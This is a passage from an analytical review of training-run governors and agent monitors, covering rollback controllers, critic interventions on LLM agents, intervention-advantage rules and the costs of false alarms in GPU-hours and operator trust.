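Suppose that ε = 0.5, α = 0.1 and the reference is 2.00. If an update gives a probe loss of 2.30, it passes and the reference rises to 2.03. If the next update gives a loss of 9.00, the excess is 6.97 and the controller rejects the update.

To undo a bad update, the governor has to restore the optimiser's earlier state as well as the parameters. Otherwise, Adam's running averages would still contain the bad gradient and would keep pushing the parameters in the wrong direction.

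Or gives the extra computation as

γ = (1/q) × (C_probe/C_step),

where q is the number of updates between measurements and the two costs are those of one probe measurement and one training step. A training step costs roughly three times as much per example as a measurement, because it also has to compute gradients. With batches of 128, as in Or's image experiment, probing 16 examples at every update therefore adds about 16/384, or 4%. Measuring at every tenth update would cut this to 0.4%, but a bad update could then go unnoticed for nine more, and the rollback would discard all ten.

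The safe state also takes up memory, since it is a full copy of the model and of the optimiser's running averages. Storing that copy is easy for a small model but could be a serious burden for one with 375 billion parameters.

### Why the batch's own loss is a noisier trigger

The learner already computes a loss on every batch, so a governor could monitor it without running the model again. But the loss varies from batch to batch because each batch contains different examples, and some are harder than others. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of s, the average over a batch of B examples has a standard deviation of s/√B. With s = 1 and B = 128, the batch loss typically varies by about 0.09 even if the model doesn't change.

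A probe set of 16 examples is a worse sample of the data, with an error of about 0.25. But the examples are the same every time, so most of the error cancels when the controller subtracts an earlier measurement from a later one. The difference then reflects how the parameters have changed.

The batch loss also reveals damage late, because the learner computes it before the update and the damage first appears in the loss on the next batch. Or reports that a simple rollback rule based on the training loss detected the failure late and raised frequent false alarms.

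This objection is weaker for very large runs. The K2 Team's largest model used batches of 4,096 sequences, which reduces the wobble to s/64, and its monitor waits for ten high readings in a row. A fixed probe set also has a weakness, because 16 examples cannot represent everything a large model learns. If all 16 are in English, an update that ruins the model's French may go undetected.

### What the guarantee allows

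Or proves that every update the controller accepts satisfies y(θ_new) ≤ ŷ + ε, so the accepted model's probe loss can't exceed the reference by more than ε, however bad the optimiser's proposal. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss, because the inequality restates the acceptance rule. Or does not claim that the learner will converge or that losses on other data will stay low.

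A slow decline can get past the rule. In the worst case, every accepted loss sits exactly ε above the reference, and then

ŷ_new = (1 − α)ŷ + α(ŷ + ε) = ŷ + αε.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the reference rises by 0.05 at every update, and each new loss is acceptable because the previous ones raised the reference. An image classifier with ten classes and a reference of 0.5 could get as bad as random guessing, a loss of about 2.3, in about 27 updates without a rejection. Over n updates, the probe loss can rise by as much as [1 + (n − 1)α]ε, or about 13 after 250 updates. The bound given by Or, nε, would allow a rise of 125.

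A smaller α slows this drift but also makes the reference slower to follow improvements. If the probe loss has fallen quickly from 4 to 2, the reference may still be at 3. An update that pushes the loss back up to 3.4 then passes, although it undoes most of the progress. A second test, against the lowest reference so far, would catch both problems but raise more false alarms when the probe loss rises for a harmless reason.

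The controller can also get stuck rejecting updates from a healthy learner, because the reference doesn't move after a rejection. Suppose the reference is 2.0, and engineers move the run to new machines on which the same model's probe loss is 2.6. The excess is 0.6, so the controller rejects the next update, restores the old state and keeps the reference at 2.0. It rejects the following updates too, so the learner stops learning unless a single update lowers the probe loss by at least 0.1.

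When Mellum2's developers moved to a cluster and halved the number of parallel workers, a secondary loss that balances work within the model shifted because the software averaged it differently, even though the model had not changed. A controller could check for this by measuring the safe state again. If that state now fails the test too, the measurement has changed, and the controller should reset its reference or alert an operator.

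Some faults begin before the failure is visible. The K2 Team had to roll back about 3,500 updates to get its run past update 199,538. Or's controller keeps only the most recent accepted state, so it could not have made that rollback by rejecting updates one at a time.

### How Or tested it

Or tested the controller on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The Transformer learned to predict the next character of artificial text. Each run lasted 250 updates. From update 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates. Each experiment used 20 random seeds, and the runs with and without the controller started from the same parameters and used the same batches in the same order.

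In both experiments, the loss of the unprotected runs rose sharply and recovered slowly, while the controller kept the peak lower and returned training to normal sooner. Part of this advantage may come from restoring the optimiser's running averages. Both learners used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and ten greatly inflated gradients make these averages far too large. Later steps are then far too short, which by itself slows an unprotected run's recovery.

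The failure Or chose also favours the controller. Gradient clipping would have removed most of a 300-fold amplification, but Or compared the controller with unprotected runs and with rollback based on the training loss, not with clipped training.

Or writes in one place that the probe measurement introduces no false alarms during normal training, and in another that rollbacks were rare outside the ten bad updates, but gives no measured rate. Each model went through 4,800 normal updates, 240 in each of 20 runs. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, assuming the updates are independent. At that rate, the 1.1 million updates of the K2 Team's mid-sized models would include more than 600 needless rejections. Each would waste only one update, so a few hundred might be acceptable. The greater danger is that a harmless shift can start an endless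 run of rejections, which a test of 250 updates under constant conditions is unlikely to reveal.

### LBW-Guard and the choice of baseline

A governor can also try to keep a run stable without undoing anything. *Learn-by-Wire Training Control Governance* (Radianis, 2026) presents LBW-Guard, a layer above AdamW that watches the run and adjusts, within limits, how the optimiser applies its updates. The main experiments adapt Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model, to Wikipedia text using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better.

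| Setting | AdamW | With LBW-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference setting | 13.21 | 10.74 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 659.76 | 10.33 |
| Learning rate 0.003 | 1,885.24 | 11.57 |

In the reference setting, training with the guard also took 357 seconds instead of 393. The differences are striking but depend heavily on whether the comparison with AdamW was fair.

When Radianis tested AdamW with gradients clipped to a maximum length of 1.0, perplexity was 659.76, identical to the figure in the table. Either the original baseline already included this clipping, or no gradient was longer than 1.0. Lowering the maximum to 0.5 raised perplexity to 891.37.

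Clipping predictably failed here because AdamW divides each step by the size of recent gradients. If every gradient shrinks by half, the steps stay about the same length, so a learning rate that is much too high stays too high. The obvious remedy is to lower the rate, so the important comparison is between LBW-Guard and AdamW at a well-chosen learning rate. The two stress tests do not make that comparison because Radianis deliberately set the rate too high for AdamW.

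The reference setting comes closer, but it was probably not well tuned either, since LBW-Guard did better at a learning rate of 0.001 than in the reference setting (10.33 against 10.74). The experiments are good evidence that a governor can rescue a badly configured short run, but weak evidence that it improves on a carefully chosen learning rate. For a seven-minute run, a developer could find a good learning rate by trying several. That is impossible for a run that lasts months, so a governor that can rescue a bad configuration would be worth much more there. Radianis has yet to show that LBW-Guard works at that scale.

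### Prevention inside the optimiser

Preventing bad updates can improve a healthy run, whereas a governor that rolls them back can at best leave it as it was. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* describes a method that limits how strongly an update can stretch a layer's output in any one direction, instead of shrinking the whole gradient. The method lowered validation loss with every optimiser tested, including AdamW. *AGGC*, which gives each group of parameters its own changing clipping limit, raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 72.93%.

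The K2 Team counted 376 spikes in its largest run, including those on abandoned branches, despite several ordinary preventive measures. The team raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and clipping took effect on 1.5% of updates in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The team also set β₂, which controls how slowly Adam forgets squared gradients, to 0.95. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports that lowering β₂ from the usual 0.999 reduced spikes in its experiments.

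A lower learning rate might have prevented more of the spikes. In five of the six models, the team held the rate at its peak throughout the main training stage, and spikes continued until late in the run. In the 0.9B model, the rate declined steadily, and 91% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training. The team suspects the constant high rate explains the difference, though the models also differ in size. But a lower rate slows learning at every update, including the great majority that would have been harmless, whereas a rollback delays training only when it happens.

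A governor in that run also could not have predicted the spikes from the length of the gradient. An unusually long gradient raised the odds of a spike only in the last ten updates before it. In the first phase, each standard deviation of extra length multiplied those odds by 1.9. The team thinks these long gradients may already be part of the spike. The length of earlier gradients gave no measurable warning.

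Even a well-prepared run needs a way to recover, but recovery works best when something changes before training resumes. A rollback that restores the same parameters, optimiser memory, data and learning rate risks the same failure. PaLM's engineers changed the data, and OPT's changed the learning rate. A fast governor could perform the rollback and leave the choice of what to change to a slower governor, such as Rao and Advani's AI Training Manager, or to an engineer.

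## When does acting on an alarm do more good than harm?

An alarm can be correct and the intervention still useless, as when the K2 Team's run kept resuming from the same bad checkpoint. A governor therefore needs to predict separately whether the learner will fail if left alone and whether intervening would improve the outcome. A well-chosen cut in the learning rate can also improve a run that was never going to fail.

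Most measurements of whether acting on an alarm does more good than harm come from agents and robots. Researchers can run an agent's task hundreds of times with and without an intervention, but few developers could do this with a training run that lasts months.

### The disruption and recovery rule

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that could intervene. An intervention recovers a task if the agent fails alone but succeeds with the monitor. It disrupts a task if the agent succeeds alone but fails with the monitor. The effect on the success rate depends on three numbers:

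- p is the failure rate, the share of tasks on which the agent fails alone.
- r is the recovery rate, the share of those failures that become successes.
- d is the disruption rate, the share of the agent's successes that become failures.

Out of all tasks, the monitor recovers pr and disrupts (1 − p)d, so the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when p(r + d) > d, so intervening helps only if

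p > d/(r + d).

If r and d are equal, intervening helps when the agent would fail on more than half of its tasks. If d is three times r, intervening helps only when the agent would fail on more than 75% of them.

Vasudev and colleagues piloted the rule on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using an agent that ran on the language model Qwen-3-8B. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which gives a threshold failure rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent alone failed 89% of the time, so the rule favoured intervening. The expected gain was 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points.

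The pilot's gain of 4.7 points does not confirm the rule, because the rule is an accounting identity and always gives the right answer on the data used to calculate r and d. It becomes a prediction only when a designer applies those rates to new tasks, and the pilot's rates were uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, three for each task, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

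### One critic and three agents

The monitor in these experiments, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, is a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier tasks, each labelled by whether the task eventually succeeded. During a new task, the critic estimates the probability of failure, and an estimate above 60% triggers one of two interventions. A rollback undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. A warning leaves the action in place and adds a message that the agent may be heading for failure. Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with and without calibration, which adjusts the critic's probabilities to match how often failures occur. The agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

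The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The main tests used three agents and three sets of tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, and GAIA has varied tasks for a digital assistant. The table shows success rates, with the best of the four variants in each row, so it makes the critic look better than it is.

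| Tasks | Agent | Alone | With critic (best variant) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
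| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

A high failure rate did not guarantee that the critic would help. Qwen alone failed on 81% of GAIA tasks, and the critic still made it worse. If the critic made no difference, a gain as large as Qwen's on ALFWorld would occur about 1.4% of the time. But that gain came from the best of four variants, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not its exact size.

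The harm on HotpotQA came from tasks that the agent alone would have solved in its first two steps. For example, Qwen alone immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", to a question about a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that means "ghost man". After three interventions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English term. MiniMax often ran out of steps after repeated rollbacks, and the share of its tasks with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

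Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps, but waiting has a drawback when most tasks are failing. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions eliminated the whole gain. Qwen succeeded on 5.8% of tasks with late warnings, the same as it did alone, and on 4.3% with late rollbacks.

### Does the critic's accuracy matter?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that r and d depend mainly on the agent, so the critic's accuracy is secondary. Their best evidence is that some agents tolerate interruptions much better than others. Without calibration, the critic intervened at similar rates with GLM (about 2.5 times per task) and MiniMax (2.8 times). Rollbacks left GLM's success rate on HotpotQA unchanged but cut MiniMax's by 26 points.

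Their second piece of evidence is weaker. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random. Vasudev and colleagues infer that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. But if the critic barely beat random timing, it was not distinguishing good moments to intervene from bad ones in practice, whatever its AUROC. The comparison therefore cannot show that a critic with better timing would do little good.

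Other results from the same experiments suggest that the alarm's accuracy matters a great deal. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the effect of rolling back only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail, and MiniMax's loss of 25.5 points on HotpotQA became a gain of 4.0. The agent and the type of intervention were the same, so the difference of nearly 30 points comes from avoiding false alarms. Perfect prediction would prevent almost all of the damage, though it would add little to an unassisted agent's success rate.

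The critic also raised far more false alarms than one would expect from its AUROC. In one run of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly. When the critic was added, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the questions. Even if those 78 included all 42 that Qwen alone got wrong, the other 36 were among the 58 it got right, so the false-alarm rate was at least 62%.

AUROC can miss this problem because it measures only how a monitor ranks cases. Suppose a critic gives every success a failure probability of 0.7 and every failure 0.9. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.6 it interrupts every task. A higher threshold would solve the problem in this example. Changing the threshold did not solve it for Qwen, which scored below 57% on HotpotQA at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. With 100 questions, however, a gap of a few points could be chance.

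AUROC can also be high because some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor based only on these averages assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task because all ten attempts have the same score. The predictor can therefore help decide which tasks to attempt, but not when to interrupt an attempt.

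Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined large collections of agent runs and found that more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC compared runs from different tasks or different models. Within a single task, monitors that judged a run early had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, while stopping runs early became worthwhile at roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Vasudev and colleagues report no within-task AUROC, so part of their critic's 0.94 may come from telling hard questions from easy ones.

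Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula that separates the quality of the alarm from the quality of the intervention. Suppose that an alarm makes the agent abandon its attempt and start again from scratch. Let t be the share of failing attempts that trigger an alarm, f the false-alarm rate, and s the chance that the fresh attempt succeeds. Then

r = ts and d = f(1 − s).

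A recovery requires a correct alarm and a successful restart, while a disruption requires a false alarm and a failed restart. Suppose p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so that the monitor is right 90% of the time. If restarts succeed with probability s, intervening changes the success rate by 0.5s − 0.05. The success rate falls by 5 points if restarts never succeed and rises by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. The monitor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so Vasudev and colleagues are right that accuracy alone cannot determine whether to intervene. But disruptions are proportional to f, so a monitor with half as many false alarms causes half as many disruptions.

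The value of restarting can also vary sharply between models. Jain and Vedam used recorded attempts at software repairs to calculate the effect of restarting an agent after 16 of its 30 permitted model calls. Success rose by 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a gain that came from a single failed attempt, and fell by 42.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luna usually solved a task early or not at all, whereas many of DeepSeek's successes came after the sixteenth call.

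### Intervention advantage

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose that monitors estimate the effect of intervening directly. For a given moment h in a task, the intervention advantage is

A(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where each Q is the expected outcome of that choice, including its cost. If these are the only two choices, the governor should intervene whenever A is positive. A survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, adopts the same target and separates it from the chance of failure.

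A rule based on the chance of failure has to treat two tasks alike if that chance is the same, even when handing over to a more capable system is the best choice in only one of them. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, a success scores 1, a failure −1 and giving up 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Suppose the agent has an 82% chance of failing either of two tasks. Continuing then has an expected score of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, ignoring a small deduction for each step. In the first task, the more capable system would certainly succeed, so a handoff scores 0.95, which is 1.59 more than continuing. In the second, the agent has already done something irreversible and nobody can succeed, so a handoff scores −1.05 and the best choice is to give up.

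Recalibrating the score does not help. Calibration methods usually apply an increasing function to every score, which cannot reverse the order of two scores or separate equal ones. Any division of cases that a threshold can make after recalibration was therefore already possible before it, with a different threshold.

Recalibration can change the number of interventions even if the threshold stays fixed. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, calibration cut GLM's interventions from 2.50 per task to 0.73 with the threshold fixed at 0.6. Raising the threshold could have had a similar effect.

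In Zhang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld, a high predicted chance of failure did not show whether the agent should hand over or give up. When the prediction was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and giving up 48%, with the two kinds of case scattered along the scale. Calibrating the agents' own confidence scores cut the average error of the probabilities from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the resulting decisions.

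### Learning from the choices not taken

An ordinary task record contains the outcome of the choice made, but not of the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by prefix branching. They replayed a task up to a chosen moment, checked that every step matched the original, and then ran each alternative from there: continuing, handing over or giving up. They used branching only during development. The finished controller chooses in about 1.4 milliseconds, based on the task so far.

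They then trained a simple prediction model several times, keeping the inputs and decision procedure the same and changing only the quantity it learned to predict. They measured regret, the average difference between the outcome of the best choice and the outcome of the controller's choice.

| What the model learned to predict | Regret on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
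| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether a handoff would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of a handoff | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of a handoff (different decision procedure) | 0.069 |

Predicting the value of a handoff instead of the chance of failure removed more than 80% of the regret. Predicting the intervention advantage, which is the difference in value between handing off and continuing, did slightly worse because the controller could also give up. It should give up when both other options are bad, and the difference between their values can't be used to tell when that is the case.

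These results depend on a strong intervention. The more capable system was ALFWorld's built-in planner, which can solve most tasks that are still solvable. When Zhang and colleagues used a planner that stopped after two or three steps, predicting the value of a handoff worked worse than predicting failure, and only the model that predicted both values still did better than predicting failure. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only to have the same language model work out its answer again.

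Another test used 300 new ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff. The controllers made their own decisions throughout, so each decision affected the inputs they received next.

| Rule | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Gave up | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
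| Act on predicted value of each choice | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller that had learned from branches handed over fewer tasks and succeeded on more. Its average value was only slightly better than the −0.010 scored by the simplest alternative, giving up on every task after one step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no error range for this small advantage. They also don't know how much of the improvement came from better timing in handing over tasks and how much from better timing in giving up.

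### Branching a training run from one checkpoint

None of these experiments involved a model in training, so applying their method there is an inference. The method does suit training well, because a checkpoint already provides a state from which two branches can start. A developer could measure the effect of an intervention as follows:

1. At an alarm, save the learner's complete state, including the optimiser's memory, the position in the training data and the state of any random-number generators.
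2. Restart from the saved state without intervening, and check that the run repeats what it did before. On large clusters it may do so only approximately, because small rounding differences can grow.
3. Run one branch with the intervention and one without, and give both the same amount of computation.
4. Compare the validation loss at the end, and average the difference over many alarms.

Comparing branches after equal computation matters most for rollbacks. If an alarm comes at update 41,200 and the governor rolls back to update 40,000, the rolled-back branch starts 1,200 updates behind. After each branch runs 5,000 further updates, evaluators should compare the rolled-back branch at update 45,000 with the continuing branch at update 46,200. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly recommends judging alarms for programming agents by whether the resulting action fixes the failure,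 and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

In training, the average intervention advantage is more useful than counts of recoveries and disruptions. An agent's task usually either succeeds or fails, but an unnecessary rollback in training usually delays the run and rarely ruins it. Suppose a governor acts on 13 alarms, of which 3 are correct. Each correct rollback lowers the final loss by 0.20, and each unnecessary one raises it by 0.01. The total benefit is 0.60 and the total harm is 0.10, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile even though most are false. If each unnecessary rollback raised the loss by 0.10 instead, the total harm would be 1.00 and acting on every alarm would not be worthwhile. *RESCUE* makes this kind of comparison for robots and derives a break-even false-alarm rate from it.

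One pair of branches is not enough to show whether an intervention helped, because chance alone can make two branches end differently. In Vasudev and colleagues' HotpotQA results, taking the better of two completed attempts raised Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary attempts without the critic, about 11 of every 100 questions failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second. These would have counted as recoveries even though there was no intervention. About as many would have succeeded first and then failed, and these would have counted as disruptions.

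RESCUE restored simulated robots to saved states and ran several copies of each branch to account for chance, starting with four per choice and increasing to sixteen where the results were close. It ran 128,340 branches in total. Among 66 failed attempts by one robot controller, 14 included a moment from which continuing had a reasonable chance of success. A scripted recovery movement raised that number to 33, but in some other conditions the same movement made success less likely.

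Branching can take a lot of compute. If the K2 Team had checked the 40 long rollbacks in its largest run by continuing each abandoned branch for another 1,000 updates, the checks would have taken 40,000 updates, or about 9% of the whole run. Testing ten of them would have taken about 2%. The team would also have needed a second cluster or had to pause the main run. For Zhang and colleagues' agents, running both branches took about twice as long as running one, but running only a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches preserved 92% of the benefit.

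Running the comparison on small models would take less computation, though the results may not apply to larger ones. Short branches also save computation, but they can make the wrong intervention look better. For example, cutting the learning rate often lowers the loss at once because smaller steps add less noise, even if it slows progress later. A branch of 500 updates might show only the early benefit.

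Recovery and disruption rates measured on agents should not be applied to training runs. A warning can make an agent reconsider and abandon a correct answer, which cannot happen to an optimiser because it does not read warnings. An agent that repeats a step after a rollback may choose differently by chance, while a training run that resumes with the same state and data may fail in the same way. Vasudev and colleagues expect their estimates from question answering to be unreliable even for programming.

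The rule requires estimates of both r and d. The training experiments by Or and by Rao and Advani provide evidence about r, but neither measured d with any precision. Measuring d on a small model takes fairly little compute. A developer can train the model several times with and without the governor, using settings known to work, and record how much worse the governed runs turn out.

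## What does a false alarm cost, and how many can be afforded?

A governor is worth having if its correct alarms prevent more harm than its false alarms cause. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and the natural one for training runs is the GPU-hour, an hour of work by one of the graphics processors that do most of the computation. Lost updates and idle hardware convert easily into GPU-hours, but a worse final model and operators' loss of trust do not.

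### Lost updates, idle hardware and staff time

Developers rarely publish how much time and compute a needless intervention wastes, partly because they seldom know that it was needless. They do publish the losses from hardware failures, which force a similar rollback and restart. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that used 480 GPUs to train a 102-billion-parameter language model. When a run ended abnormally, the developers lost 0.98 hours of training on average, and reloading the model and data took about 33 minutes. Each stop therefore used up about 1.53 hours, or 735 GPU-hours. The largest *K2-Horizon* run had forty long rollbacks, and forty stops of this length would delay the end of training by about two and a half days.

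The time lost to an interruption varies enormously between systems. *L4* (2025) reports that each hardware failure during the training of BLOOM, an older language model that used 384 GPUs, wiped out 1.5 hours of training and took another 5 to 10 hours to recover from, or roughly 2,500 to 4,400 GPU-hours in total. *Leto* (2026) gives a recovery time of 88 seconds for a system that keeps checkpoints in memory and has a replacement process partly prepared. On 480 GPUs, that is about 12 GPU-hours.

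A rollback past the most recent checkpoint repeats more training. In one *K2-Horizon* rollback, the spike began at update 84,114 and the run resumed from update 82,001, so it had to repeat more than 2,100 updates from before the spike.

A pause can waste more GPU time than a rollback because the hardware sits idle. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that their system resolved GPU memory errors in 10 seconds on average, but needed 71 minutes when the loss was no longer a valid number. Bad data, a programming error or a faulty chip can each cause such a loss, so the system tests the hardware, then tries again, then undoes recent code changes. A 71-minute pause on the 9,600 GPUs of their largest production jobs uses up about 11,400 GPU-hours. A false alarm could take even longer to investigate, since there is no fault to find.

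Wan and colleagues also deliberately accept some false alarms. When a job hangs, their system may remove a group of eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. Removing seven healthy machines, each with eight GPUs, for almost three hours wastes as much GPU time as leaving the whole cluster idle for one minute. For network faults, which often clear up by themselves, the system waits for repeated alerts before removing anything.

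The staff time taken up by false alarms can justify much more caution in raising alarms. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts GPU failures in a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. A false alarm can make staff move a job, diagnose a healthy machine or arrange a replacement. The developers therefore chose the threshold that made the largest share of alarms correct while still catching a minimum share of failures. Waiting for staff also lengthens a stop. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 3.3 hours when operators restarted training by hand and 1.9 hours when the software retried automatically, though the operators may have handled harder failures.

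### Does a needless intervention make the final model worse?

A single rollback probably doesn't make the trained model worse. *LayerCheck* (2026) compares fine-tuning runs that failed and recovered from a checkpoint with runs that never failed. After one such recovery, a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the one that never failed on six of seven tests and lower on the other, with no difference larger than one point. Differences this small are most likely due to chance, so a needless rollback mainly wastes time.

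A needless cut in the learning rate can do lasting harm. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a large cut prevented loss spikes when training chemistry models, but slowed learning and led to a higher final loss.

Interventions can also distort what the learner learns from. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a language model attempts mathematical problems and the optimiser reinforces the successful attempts. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cuts short any attempt that seems to be failing and scores it as a failure. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.25% on a mathematics competition when trained without this rule and 46.3% when trained with it. When the same proportion of attempts were stopped at random, it scored 42.4%. Random stopping therefore lowered the score by more than the rule raised it, though these are small differences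 on one competition. The rule wrongly cut short 2.7% of attempts on average, but its benefit evidently outweighed the harm.

A false alarm does the most damage when it ends a whole run, but how much depends on how many other runs there are. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) tests a rule for a method that evolves neural networks. The rule ends any trial whose best score is still below 0.140 at the third generation. It saved 41.6% of the computation and ended 8 of the 83 trials that would have succeeded, all of them slow starters. A developer who wants one good network still has 75 successes to choose from. If the developer had only one run and it was going to succeed, the same false-alarm rate would mean about a 10% chance of losing it.

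### Operators who stop trusting the alarm

False alarms can also make people slower to act on real ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that when designers set thresholds very low to miss as few emergencies as possible, most alarms turn out to be false, and operators come to respond late or not at all.

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from hospitals, where researchers call the problem alarm fatigue. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers recorded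 intensive-care nurses silencing, ignoring, switching off or responding late to 61.1% of alarms. After the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53.06%. Of 48 studies of alerts in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found mainly positive ones.

The effect looks smaller when researchers measure response times. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. The researchers estimated that another 120 alarms an hour, about as many as the two busier departments already had, would delay the response to a high-severity alarm by about one second and to a low-severity alarm by 25. Staff apparently kept responding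 quickly to high-severity alarms even when alarms were frequent.

A single false alarm may do little damage to trust. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that 25.2% of false alarms in a driving experiment lowered participants' trust within ten seconds, while 18.5% raised it.

Engineers who supervise a training run get far fewer alarms than nurses do, so we can't apply the hospital percentages to them. But ignoring alarms would still make them miss failures. If a monitor detects 90% of failures and the engineers ignore a third of its alarms, they act on only 60% of failures. An automatic governor acts on every alarm, but an engineer who loses patience with it can turn it off.

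### The break-even false-alarm rate

Suppose a designer divides a run into periods of equal length, and the governor can raise at most one alarm in each. Four quantities determine how many false alarms the designer can afford:

- p is the share of periods with a real failure.
- d is the share of those failures that the monitor detects. (In the previous section, d stood for the disruption rate.)
- S is the saving from each detected failure, after subtracting the cost of the intervention.
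- C is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

If f is the false-alarm rate, the governor saves pdS per period on average and wastes (1 − p)fC. The two are equal at the break-even rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × dS/C.

Suppose p = 2%, d = 90%, S = 10,000 GPU-hours and C = 500 GPU-hours. Then f* is about 37%. In 1,000 periods, the governor detects 18 of the 20 failures and saves 180,000 GPU-hours. It would waste as much by raising 360 false alarms in the 980 healthy periods. If each detected failure saves only 500 GPU-hours, f* falls to about 1.8%, or 18 false alarms.

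These inputs are plausible, though no developer has measured all four for the same run. Lablup's 735 GPU-hours is close to the assumed 500, and using it for C gives a break-even rate of 25% in the first example. The largest *K2-Horizon* run had about 1,800 intervals between checkpoints and 40 long rollbacks, which is a long rollback in 2.2% of intervals, although some of these may have been unnecessary.

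The failure rate p has to be estimated from runs like those the governor will supervise. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers and used the first five passes through the data to predict, very accurately, which classifiers would finish in the better half. But they deliberately chose many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so the failure rate in their data would be the wrong p for an ordinary set of runs. They also advise against letting such predictions end runs without human oversight.

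The break-even rate is a ceiling, not a target. At f*, the governor does no better than never intervening. Its average benefit per period is

(1 − p)C(f* − f),

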